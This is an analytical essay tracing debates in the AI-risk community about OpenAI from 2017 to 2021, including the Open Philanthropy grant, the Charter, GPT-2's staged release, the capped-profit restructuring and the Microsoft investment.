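Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, which some people considered a bargain, was the problem. If $30 million meant little to a laboratory with $1 billion, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a major funder of AI safety. He worried that a donor or recruit arriving a year later would see Open Philanthropy supporting OpenAI, hear no criticism from Open Philanthropy's other grantees, and assume that everyone agreed.

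Commenters replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement, because it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. One added that OpenAI might not have received all the money it had been pledged, so $30 million might be a significant share of what it actually had. This was a good point, since OpenAI spent only about $30 million in 2017. Hoffman answered that if the money mattered, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that made AI more dangerous, and if it didn't, Open Philanthropy was lending OpenAI its reputation. Like his original essay, this shows that the grant had a downside in either case, but not that the downside outweighed the value of influence over OpenAI.

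### Did the influence work?

At the end of the three years, Open Philanthropy planned to assess whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk and whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time", though he didn't name any decision it had changed. He rejected the view that the grant had done more harm than good. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

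Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy was set up to give away, was only slightly more specific on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Karnofsky had spoken up for safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what he could legally share. He also said that it is hard to establish what any single director has changed, which is roughly the difficulty Constantin had predicted in 2017.

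Moskovitz also disputed that OpenAI had sold the seat. He said Altman had invited the funder to join in and would not have minded a refusal. OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant, and Moskovitz thought the most likely difference was that it would have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner than 2019. He hoped the grant had therefore slowed AI down. That is possible, but if the money was enough to delay the search for investors, it was probably also enough to pay for some capabilities research.

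Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who joined it that year, was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

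## 2018 to 2019: the Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

In 2015 Altman had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI dropped that promise on 9 April 2018, when it published the Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI also promised to help a careful rival that was about to build AGI first. Ten months later it held back most of its language model GPT-2. These steps largely answered the objection to openness, but did much less to satisfy people who thought OpenAI should not be a leading laboratory at all.

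### From sharing AI to sharing its benefits

The founders had wanted to spread AI itself as broadly as possible, but in the Charter OpenAI promised to spread its benefits. It would use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for everyone's good, and would avoid uses of AI that harmed humanity or unduly concentrated power. One laboratory could keep an AGI to itself and still honour that promise by sharing the benefits, so the Charter, unlike the founders' earlier plan, did not depend on many AIs keeping one another in check.

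OpenAI still published most of its research in 2018. In the Charter, it said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to the partial openness that Bostrom had favoured. But OpenAI did not say how it would decide what to withhold, and Bostrom had already pointed out that a reversible policy of openness does not commit a lab to sharing advanced AI. Someone who had supported OpenAI in 2015 out of fear of a monopoly had less assurance after the Charter that it would share advanced AI.

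The change was smaller than Altman's remarks to Levy make it seem. Brockman had already said publicly in January 2016 that only the mission was immutable, that everything else was a tactic, and that OpenAI would put safety first if there was a conflict.

The AI-risk community responded to the Charter warmly but quietly. One LessWrong user thought it was very important news and was puzzled that nobody on the site had mentioned it. Another found it encouraging because OpenAI's goals had previously seemed dubious or confusing. An alignment newsletter writer was excited by the promise to help a rival, and took it as a sign that the main developers might cooperate and avoid a race.

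### Would OpenAI stop competing?

OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late AGI development becoming a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

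If OpenAI kept this promise, the gain could be large. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, merging the only two teams would remove the risk of disaster, while merging two of five would reduce it only from 80% to 75%. The promise would therefore help most if OpenAI and one careful rival were far ahead of everyone else, roughly as Hoffman had pictured OpenAI and DeepMind.

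OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it gives no outside body a say. A laboratory that has spent years trying to win has a motive to find its rival unworthy, and Bostrom had warned that most groups consider themselves exceptionally altruistic. Even people without that motive might disagree. One LessWrong user suspected that MIRI and OpenAI meant different things by "safety-conscious", and wished the two organizations had argued about it in public in 2018.

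The trigger is also hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's progress from outside, while the competitor had reasons to hide it. The competitor must also be likely to build AGI first. Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 55% chance of success within two years and gave itself 60%. It could reasonably conclude that the promise didn't apply, although both laboratories would be most tempted to cut corners in this kind of close race. The promise also doesn't cover a reckless rival, so OpenAI would presumably keep racing Alexander's Dr. Amoral as hard as it could.

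Two years before AGI is also late to stop competing. Alexander later explained the problem in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his second blog, Astral Codex Ten. A forecasting site had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which he thought was probably an overreaction. If the new date was right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. A laboratory that helped bring the date forward could step aside at the end, as promised, and still leave them with far less time than they would have had without it. Some LessWrong users asked why OpenAI didn't join DeepMind straight away if it was so worried about racing.

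The Charter includes no monitor or penalty to enforce the promise, which bound only OpenAI. One LessWrong user wrote that people had tried to persuade other leading developers to adopt something similar, but named none that had agreed. OpenAI's nonprofit board could have insisted that OpenAI keep the promise, since OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the board would have had to judge the rival with the same poor information.

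*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out new principles for OpenAI that leave out the Charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI had decided it would no longer do so. That slightly overstates the change, since Altman neither withdrew the promise nor mentioned the Charter. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. He also wanted to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", which is closer to OpenAI's 2015 plan than to the Charter.

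The promise is best understood as a statement of good intentions. It showed that OpenAI's leaders understood race dynamics and were willing to say so, which critics had reason to doubt in 2015. But it gave competitors little reason to slow down.

### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018, MIRI went much further than OpenAI in restricting publication. In MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions*, Soares announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

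Soares had two main reasons. MIRI was trying to understand the basic concepts behind alignment, and it couldn't predict whether a discovery would also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, to show how large the error could be. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery about alignment would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but researchers relied on it to invent machine learning. If MIRI's work turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing it might speed up AI in ways that would take years to notice.

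His other reason was that MIRI's researchers had found themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares preferred to let them have an idea first and worry afterwards about whether to publish it.

Some of Soares's reasons for the policy had little to do with danger. Writing for outsiders took time, and few machine-learning researchers used MIRI's results. The policy is therefore only partial evidence that MIRI had come to fear openness more. Soares said MIRI would have adopted it years earlier if not for its drawbacks, which he still expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. The donors' problem was similar to the one Hibbard had raised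 when he asked how the public could know that a secretive Dr. Good was good.

MIRI and OpenAI were both becoming more secretive in 2018. OpenAI expected to publish less overall but to put more weight on sharing safety research, while MIRI was withholding its safety research. Soares allowed for an exception if a project approached MIRI with a commitment to the common good, an adequate "security mindset" and a large interest in MIRI's kind of basic research. He didn't say whether OpenAI qualified, though he praised Christiano, who worked there, as a top-tier researcher tackling the core problems directly.

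### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a program adjusts during training. Given the opening of a text, it could often write another page or more in coherent English, although it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI quoted the Charter's prediction that it would publish less, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was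 right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give people time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months. The parameter counts below are OpenAI's corrected figures. It originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
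|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI hadn't announced this schedule in February, when it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI switched from withholding the model to a "staged release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) described the stages as giving OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each model before it released a larger one. OpenAI also gave the unreleased models to selected research partners.

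The partners found some reasons for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in one test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the accuracy of existing methods was only in the low to mid 90s.

By November OpenAI had decided that releasing the full model would add little danger. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported that readers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August model's 6.72. The May model had scored 6.07, so most of the gain since May had come with the August release. A research centre on extremism had shown that GPT-2 could be adapted to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had already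 released larger models. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give future developers a full example to study.

### A rehearsal for restraint

Many people in the press and on Twitter called the February decision a publicity stunt. A post on the machine-learning site fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), interpreted OpenAI's worry as being about scale. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors. Many companies could probably afford to copy GPT-2.

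Some AI-risk writers were more sympathetic to the staged release because they cared less about GPT-2 than about the habits researchers might form. They thought developers who learned to hold back a fairly harmless model in 2019 might find it easier to hold back a dangerous one later. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, provided the best test of this idea.

Leahy had tried to build his own copy of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training it for about a week on Google hardware more powerful than OpenAI's, which Google lent him for free. He had spent about 200 hours and between €600 and €800 on the project. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July 2019, explained his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words and asked readers to change his mind.

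Leahy spent an hour talking with OpenAI's staff, who gave him a better picture of the risks but didn't persuade him to withhold the model. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him by arguing that someone would eventually create a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. He said that releasing GPT-2 over OpenAI's objections would make that habit harder to form, even if OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2. Leahy kept most of his original opinions about the model but decided not to publish it.

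Leahy's copy also didn't work very well. *Addendum* compared the two models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. OpenAI's model scored 8.63, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about nine equally likely words. Leahy's scored 109.47. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had released in February. He still thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

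On LessWrong, the user who started a discussion of the episode was delighted that Leahy, who could have overruled OpenAI alone, had instead asked for criticism and listened to it. The user considered this a good way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Another user thought the decision was purely symbolic, because the model was too weak to matter, and suspected that attention from high-status people had helped change Leahy's mind. Leahy agreed that it was mostly symbolic, but said he wanted cooperation to be the default before somebody succeeded. A third user thought he should have contacted OpenAI privately before announcing a date.

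Leahy was right that withholding the model could matter as a gesture even if the model itself didn't. But he had already published his code and instructions for building the dataset, so he was withholding little more than the results of a week's computing. He had enough hardware and followed OpenAI's description as closely as he could, so his failure is better evidence for Krakovna's earlier point that it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper.

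OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a full-sized version. Hugging Face and the developers of a similar model called GROVER had also held back their largest models. Then two master's students with no experience of language modelling released their own replication. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that so many people could do the same that secrecy was pointless, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. More groups had held back than a cynic would have predicted, but one group was enough to undo their restraint, as Alexander had feared in 2015.

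### What GPT-2 could teach

OpenAI had called its February decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper from Bostrom's institute, traces this term to computer security. People who find a software flaw often delay publishing it so that the developer can fix it first. A delay is less useful for a text generator, because no patch can make readers harder to fool.

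The analogy is weaker still for superintelligence. OpenAI was worried about malicious users, like Levy's Dr. Evil, whereas Alexander's main fear was an AI that its own builders couldn't control. Staged release works if a small model shows what a larger one will do, and if people can recover from any harm they discover. Alexander expected some kinds of fault to appear only at human level, so a laboratory could release a series of harmless models in stages and learn nothing about them.

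Later judgements of the decision were mixed. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it. Clark thought people could be right about what would happen and still be very bad at judging when. By 2024, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing steadily stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. AI-risk writers had hoped that developers would learn when to hold a model back, whereas the lesson Altman describes is mainly about how to keep releasing models.

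In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a book-length study with a chapter on GPT-2, Shevlane concludes that the existing scientific field provides "an insecure footing" for new ways of governing AI research. The GPT-2 episode fits that conclusion, since OpenAI had no power over the other groups and the restraint lasted only as long as they all chose to cooperate.

### Still a leading laboratory

OpenAI had now accepted much of the case against publishing everything, but it had also committed to the role Hoffman objected to. It wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly when it made its grant.

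GPT-2 shows why keeping a model secret doesn't answer Hoffman's objection. OpenAI withheld the full version but announced that it had got better results by scaling up an earlier model, and that it expected further gains from more data and computing power. By August, Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI may not have caused this, since other researchers had published similar ideas about scale and Nvidia might have tried it anyway. But OpenAI acknowledged in its February announcement that the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research, and that nobody could control such work without slowing AI as a whole. The LessWrong users who had worried about speed since 2015 would have seen that as a reason to slow down.

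## 2019 to 2020: the capped-profit company, the Microsoft deal and a new line of criticism

Staying at the front of AI research was expensive. On 11 March 2019, less than a month after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors. Critics could now argue that a lab that depends on investors will compromise its safety mission to satisfy them. AI-risk writers were slow to make this argument, and many of the people most worried about AGI thought the change was sensible.

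### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to scale up much faster than it had planned at its founding. It expected to need billions of dollars in the coming years for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Its founding donors had pledged $1 billion in total. Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that many of OpenAI's largest rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and didn't have to pay market rates for server time.

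Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees were limited partners with a financial stake, and the original nonprofit controlled the company as general partner. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time. Directors with stakes couldn't vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.

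OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because it limited what each investor could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
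| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion (90%) |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion (99%) |

TechCrunch used the same $10 million example and said it understood why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have been enough. With a cap of 10 times, the nonprofit would have received $900 million of the $1 billion in the second row.

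OpenAI's defence was that AGI would be worth far more than the company would ever owe its investors. If so, the bottom row of the table applies, and nearly everything goes to the nonprofit. The cap was therefore a plan for dividing the proceeds of AGI, which is part of what Bostrom called the political problem. It did little about the pressures on a laboratory before AGI exists, because until a stake reaches its cap, its owner gains from every extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does.

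OpenAI's profit cap varied by investor and changed over time, though people often remember it as fixed. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a later LessWrong post, points out that the 100x cap applied only to the first round and that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. In 2023 the press reported that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that rise compounds, a 100x cap would pass 1,000x in the thirteenth year. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure, and it removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

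### Microsoft's billion

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and the two companies would develop a computing platform intended to "scale to AGI". OpenAI would also license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

The companies described the licensing slightly differently. OpenAI wrote of licensing "pre-AGI technologies", which would exclude an AGI itself. Microsoft (2019) mentioned only "new AI technologies" in its press release. The wording of a press release is poor evidence of the terms of a contract that was not public, but the exception for AGI mattered a great deal to anyone worried about who would own an AGI.

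Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that Microsoft owned a significant but not majority stake in the company. Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it hadn't used. It wasn't part of the first investment round, so that round's cap of 100 times the investment didn't apply to it, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. A cap of 100 times would have allowed Microsoft to earn up to $100 billion, and even a cap of 20 times would have allowed $20 billion.

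Kahn asked how this fitted with OpenAI's founding aim of keeping AI out of the hands of giant corporations. Brockman saw no contradiction. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence was contrary to the mission.

That reply covers what Microsoft could force OpenAI to do, which was perhaps not much, but not what OpenAI might do to keep Microsoft happy. Microsoft was now OpenAI's biggest new source of money and owned the computers it ran on, and OpenAI expected to need billions more. OpenAI therefore had reasons to please Microsoft even if Microsoft never cast a vote.

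### Who was angry in 2019?

LessWrong users hardly noticed the restructuring. A listing of that week's posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site, shows that a link to OpenAI's announcement received no comments and has 13 points, compared with 10 for a guide to New York pizza restaurants posted the same day. Users were interested in AI risk, since an essay that Christiano posted five days later on how AI might go wrong has 434 points and 55 comments. Readers can go on voting for years, so these scores don't measure that week's reaction exactly.

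The Microsoft deal got a little more attention on the Effective Altruism Forum. EdoArad's post *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI* (2019) linked to the news and received two comments. The first commenter guessed that Microsoft would get much of its money back in purchases of cloud computing, and thought OpenAI was trying to make it appear that its nonprofit board was still the important one. The second commenter was "certainly concerned" that OpenAI would put less into safety and concentrate on commercial applications, but thought this would be fair, and probably correct, for an organisation that now had shareholders expecting a return.

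This second comment contains most of the new objection, though in oddly forgiving terms. Neither commenter called the deal a betrayal or said it proved that founding OpenAI had been a mistake.

The restructuring also set off a quarrel among machine-learning researchers. Alex Irpan described it the next day in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), but kept his account mostly private for over a year because so many people were yelling. One side felt betrayed. They had valued OpenAI because it stood outside the incentives of ordinary companies, and they asked what would stop it from sliding further. They worried that the cap might rise from 100 to 1,000 times investment, or that directors with stakes might use their wealth to dominate the rest.

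The other side thought the change made sense. According to Irpan, this group was mostly people who took AGI seriously as a near-term possibility, which he put at roughly a 5% chance or more. They saw the company as a necessary evil, because OpenAI needed capital to have a credible chance of building AGI and a "seat at the table" when governments made policy.

In Irpan's account, people who worried about AGI tended to support the restructuring. This was only his impression, but it would explain why LessWrong was so quiet. Karnofsky was also still on the board, which may have reassured people who trusted him.

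Irpan thought the two sides were talking past each other. OpenAI's defenders kept explaining its argument about the cost of AGI, but the critics already understood it, he wrote, and didn't think OpenAI believed it. They suspected that talk of AGI was a way to raise money, and had suspected the same of GPT-2 a month earlier. The AI-risk community's complaint was nearly the opposite. Hoffman had objected to OpenAI because it might really help to bring about a superintelligence.

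When Irpan published the post in June 2020, he wrote that perhaps nobody cared about the debate any more. Most of the people who thought OpenAI went wrong by creating the 2019 company said so later, in hindsight. Some of them had by then come to value the 2019 structure, and in 2025 they defended the caps and the nonprofit's control as promises that OpenAI was about to break.

### Will a mission bend to its investors?

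The objection became sharper in February 2020, when Karen Hao published an article on OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. She had spent three days at its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including past and current employees. She found that fierce competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had eroded the founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. An Effective Altruism Forum user quoted her conclusions in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?*.

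Someone who agreed with Alexander's 2015 essay would have been glad that OpenAI became less open, but not that it became less collaborative or that it changed because it needed money. A laboratory that drops a bad principle because it needs money could as easily drop a good one, such as the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival. When OpenAI announced the company, it repeated that it would merge with such a rival even if its investors got nothing, and the investors had signed an agreement that allowed this. But a laboratory known to be considering such a merger would find it harder to raise the next billion dollars.

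OpenAI answered that a laboratory without capital would have no influence. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a Reddit comment quoted by TechCrunch that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge" without massively increasing its spending on computing. He was probably right about the spending. DeepMind had also started with a safety mission and sold itself to Google. In a later essay read on the SSC Podcast, Scott Alexander says that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit to avoid repeating DeepMind's failure, and then found that they needed money too. Before Musk left, the founders had quarrelled over who would control a for-profit version.

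But Sutskever assumed that OpenAI should be at the cutting edge. Open Philanthropy had accepted that when it made its grant, and anyone who agreed could accept the drawbacks of having investors for the sake of influence. Hoffman and the LessWrong users who had worried about speed disagreed, and in their view it would have been better if OpenAI had been too poor to compete.

Irpan made the same assumption when he considered what might happen next. If AGI came soon, he thought, it would be good that a company with a safety team had the money to compete. If it didn't, some venture capitalists would lose their investment and the world would get some interesting research. He left out the possibility that the money would make AGI come sooner.

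He added that companies can care about extinction too, since "You can't make money if you're dead." That is true but not very reassuring, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model also want to avoid a disaster and still cut corners on safety.

In March 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on new technology and not on commercial products, and in July it said that building a product would mean changing its focus. In June 2020 it launched a product, a service that let customers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. This is some evidence for the critics' view that OpenAI would give way to commercial pressure. It isn't conclusive, because selling access also let OpenAI keep the model on its own computers and cut off people who misused it, which fit its new caution about publishing. Critics later also cited the departure of Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who left around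 the end of 2020 and went on to found Anthropic.

The investor objection is mainly about OpenAI's later conduct, since the founders had promised in 2015 to work without any need for a financial return. It applies to the founding only if they should have foreseen that a leading laboratory couldn't run on donations. Google's purchase of DeepMind was a strong hint that it couldn't, but few people in 2015, Alexander included, expected progress to depend so heavily on computing power.

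### Increased compared with what?

In August 2020 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI. Hoffman had asked a similar question in 2017, before OpenAI had investors, a Charter or GPT-3.

The most thorough answer came from a former MIRI employee, who first objected that the word "increase" means nothing without a baseline. The employee used MIRI as an example. To judge whether MIRI reduces risk, one could compare the actual world with one where all its employees vanish, where MIRI closes and they find jobs elsewhere, or where another organisation absorbs it. One could also imagine the same people and organisation without the mission, or ask only what a little more or less money would do.

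Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% with OpenAI as it is, but would be 18% if its researchers all gave up AI, 21% if they moved to Google, and 25% if OpenAI carried on as an ordinary company with no interest in safety. OpenAI then increases the risk compared with the first alternative and reduces it compared with the other two, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether OpenAI makes a catastrophe more likely.

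Hoffman, Christiano and, later, Karnofsky disagreed about OpenAI partly because each compared it with a different alternative. Hoffman compared it with a world in which DeepMind had no credible rival, Christiano with one in which Google went ahead and did something destructive, and Karnofsky with one in which some other company took OpenAI's place.

Despite this objection, the founding can still be judged against what would have happened if the founders had decided otherwise in December 2015. Closing OpenAI in 2020 is a separate question, because by then its discoveries were public and its staff were in demand, so someone could consistently regret the founding and oppose shutting the laboratory down. But nobody can observe the world without OpenAI, and the former MIRI employee gave an example that makes the comparison even harder. Suppose OpenAI exists only because its founders feared DeepMind,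 and it eventually builds a safe AI where DeepMind would have failed. Then founding DeepMind reduced the risk, even though DeepMind's own work increased it.

According to the same answer, OpenAI may have mattered mainly through its effect on the people it hired, in three ways. First, it gave them resources, which is good or bad depending on what they work on and what they could have got elsewhere. Second, it could change what they worked on, because researchers who care mostly about technical problems may not mind which one they solve, or whether a manager delays a release. Third, it could change their opinions, because people tend to pick up opinions from their colleagues, and a researcher who had lunch every day with people worried about AI might come to share the worry.

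These mechanisms are more specific than anything in the 2017 exchange, and they can work in either direction. Lunch with people who expect AGI soon, for example, may make a researcher more careful or more eager to build it first. Irpan had similarly noticed that OpenAI's founders attracted people who thought AGI was near, and that the laboratory then acted on that belief, which attracted more of them.

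One participant in the discussion hoped that people would abandon plans with a serious chance of destroying humanity, however profitable they were. The same participant suggested that commercial pressure might even help, by pushing OpenAI away from AGI and towards narrow services that each do a particular job. The researcher Eric Drexler had argued that the economic value lay in such services. The participant called this consideration "pretty weak", and later events have counted against it, since OpenAI's customers wanted general-purpose models and the money they paid helped OpenAI to build bigger ones.

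The former MIRI employee gave no overall verdict on OpenAI, but said it had improved in important ways, including that the word "Open" no longer really fitted. They thought people who took safety seriously should consider working there, especially on its safety teams. The former employee also said such discussions tended to be polite because those who know most about a laboratory are usually close to it and careful about what they say, and because it is much easier to name three researchers who are making the world safer than three who are making it more dangerous.

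## 2021 to 2025: Yudkowsky's verdict on the launch and Alexander's second look

In an October 2021 Twitter thread about how much social status billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that "the 'OpenAI' launch trashed humanity's chances of survival". He mainly criticised Musk, but extended the judgement to everyone involved. He wrote that none of them had done anything else of comparable importance, and that the net impact of their lives was their share of the harm from the launch, "plus a rounding error".

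A LessWrong user objected that Musk had also privatised spaceflight. Another explained that, from Yudkowsky's point of view, rockets hardly affect whether humanity survives. If OpenAI's launch lowered the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be eight million of the eight billion people alive, before counting future generations. If it raised the chance by the same amount, it would save an expected eight million lives, and its founders would be heroes.

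The verdict on the launch therefore depends on whether it raised or lowered the odds. Yudkowsky thought it lowered them. He claimed that the launch destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and that Musk had turned a question about how to control AI into one about who would get to own it.

### Had anyone begun to cooperate?

The best evidence of a cooperative spirit is the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. People who would soon be rivals attended it together, so "nascent" is a fair description, but there is no sign that they had agreed to share results, slow down or avoid starting new laboratories.

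The launch damaged this relationship, since Hassabis felt double-crossed, but it is much less clear that the cooperation would have lasted if OpenAI had not launched. DeepMind also failed to get Google to accept outside oversight, probably more because of Google than because of OpenAI.

Some cooperation also began after the launch, when OpenAI's researchers wrote safety papers with colleagues at Google and DeepMind. Yudkowsky could reply that joint papers are easy to produce, and that humanity needed the kind of trust that lets a leading laboratory pause without fearing a rival. That trust may have been lost in 2015, but nobody has shown that it existed before then.

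Someone on LessWrong asked for more detail on how cooperation had broken down. The people who replied discussed racing in general and cited no agreement that OpenAI had broken. One user asked what cooperation the launch was supposed to have destroyed, and whether OpenAI had stopped safety researchers from talking to one another. Another doubted that the laboratories would have cooperated over the previous six years even without OpenAI. A third pointed out that countries barely cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and thought AI would be harder because it needs less capital, offers a bigger strategic advantage and changes faster.

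Yudkowsky's claim about ownership accurately describes how the founders presented their plan to Levy. But Musk had raised the question of ownership with Hassabis two years before the launch, so the launch didn't create it.

A later LessWrong post went further and said that Musk's determination to act before talking to anyone had led to OpenAI. A reader corrected this, pointing out that Altman had arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, California, months before the launch to discuss starting a laboratory. The guests included Musk and three people who became well-known safety researchers: Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. The founders had therefore consulted people who cared about AI risk, but the reader's list of guests includes nobody from DeepMind, the laboratory whose trust they stood to lose.

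### An arms-race meter

A LessWrong commenter made the most specific criticism in the October 2021 discussion, saying that OpenAI had pushed up an imaginary "AI-arms-race-o'meter". Asked whether such a meter existed, the commenter said that, as far as they knew, nobody was tracking the race quantitatively. When another user asked which concrete actions they meant, the commenter listed three ways OpenAI had made things worse.

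One was a stronger norm of publishing. The commenter argued that OpenAI had led more people to believe that AI research should be available to everyone and to disapprove of developers who kept their work to themselves. If that attitude lasted until someone was close to building AGI, the developer's own staff and outsiders would press it to publish just when it most needed to be careful. Another user replied that OpenAI now released nothing but marketing. The commenter answered that the damage was done, because the belief had spread and new developers had already used OpenAI's publications to enter the race.

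OpenAI's share of the blame for this norm is hard to estimate. As Bostrom noted in 2016, the big technology companies already published a good deal, and researchers had career reasons to publish.

The commenter also complained that there were now two world-leading AGI laboratories instead of one, which made coordination much harder. Hoffman had made the same objection in 2017, and it applies directly to the founding. But the commenter thought this was "not as bad as it sounds", since other laboratories would plausibly have appeared before the critical period anyway. The complaint was also not specific to OpenAI, since the commenter thought it would have been about as bad or slightly worse if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

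The last complaint was that OpenAI had made its GPT technology and "scaling laws" public. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as its developer adds computing power, data and parameters. Investors can use them to estimate what they will get for their money, and the commenter thought the scaling laws were drawing in new competitors and bringing AGI closer. The information would presumably have come out eventually, but OpenAI had released it sooner.

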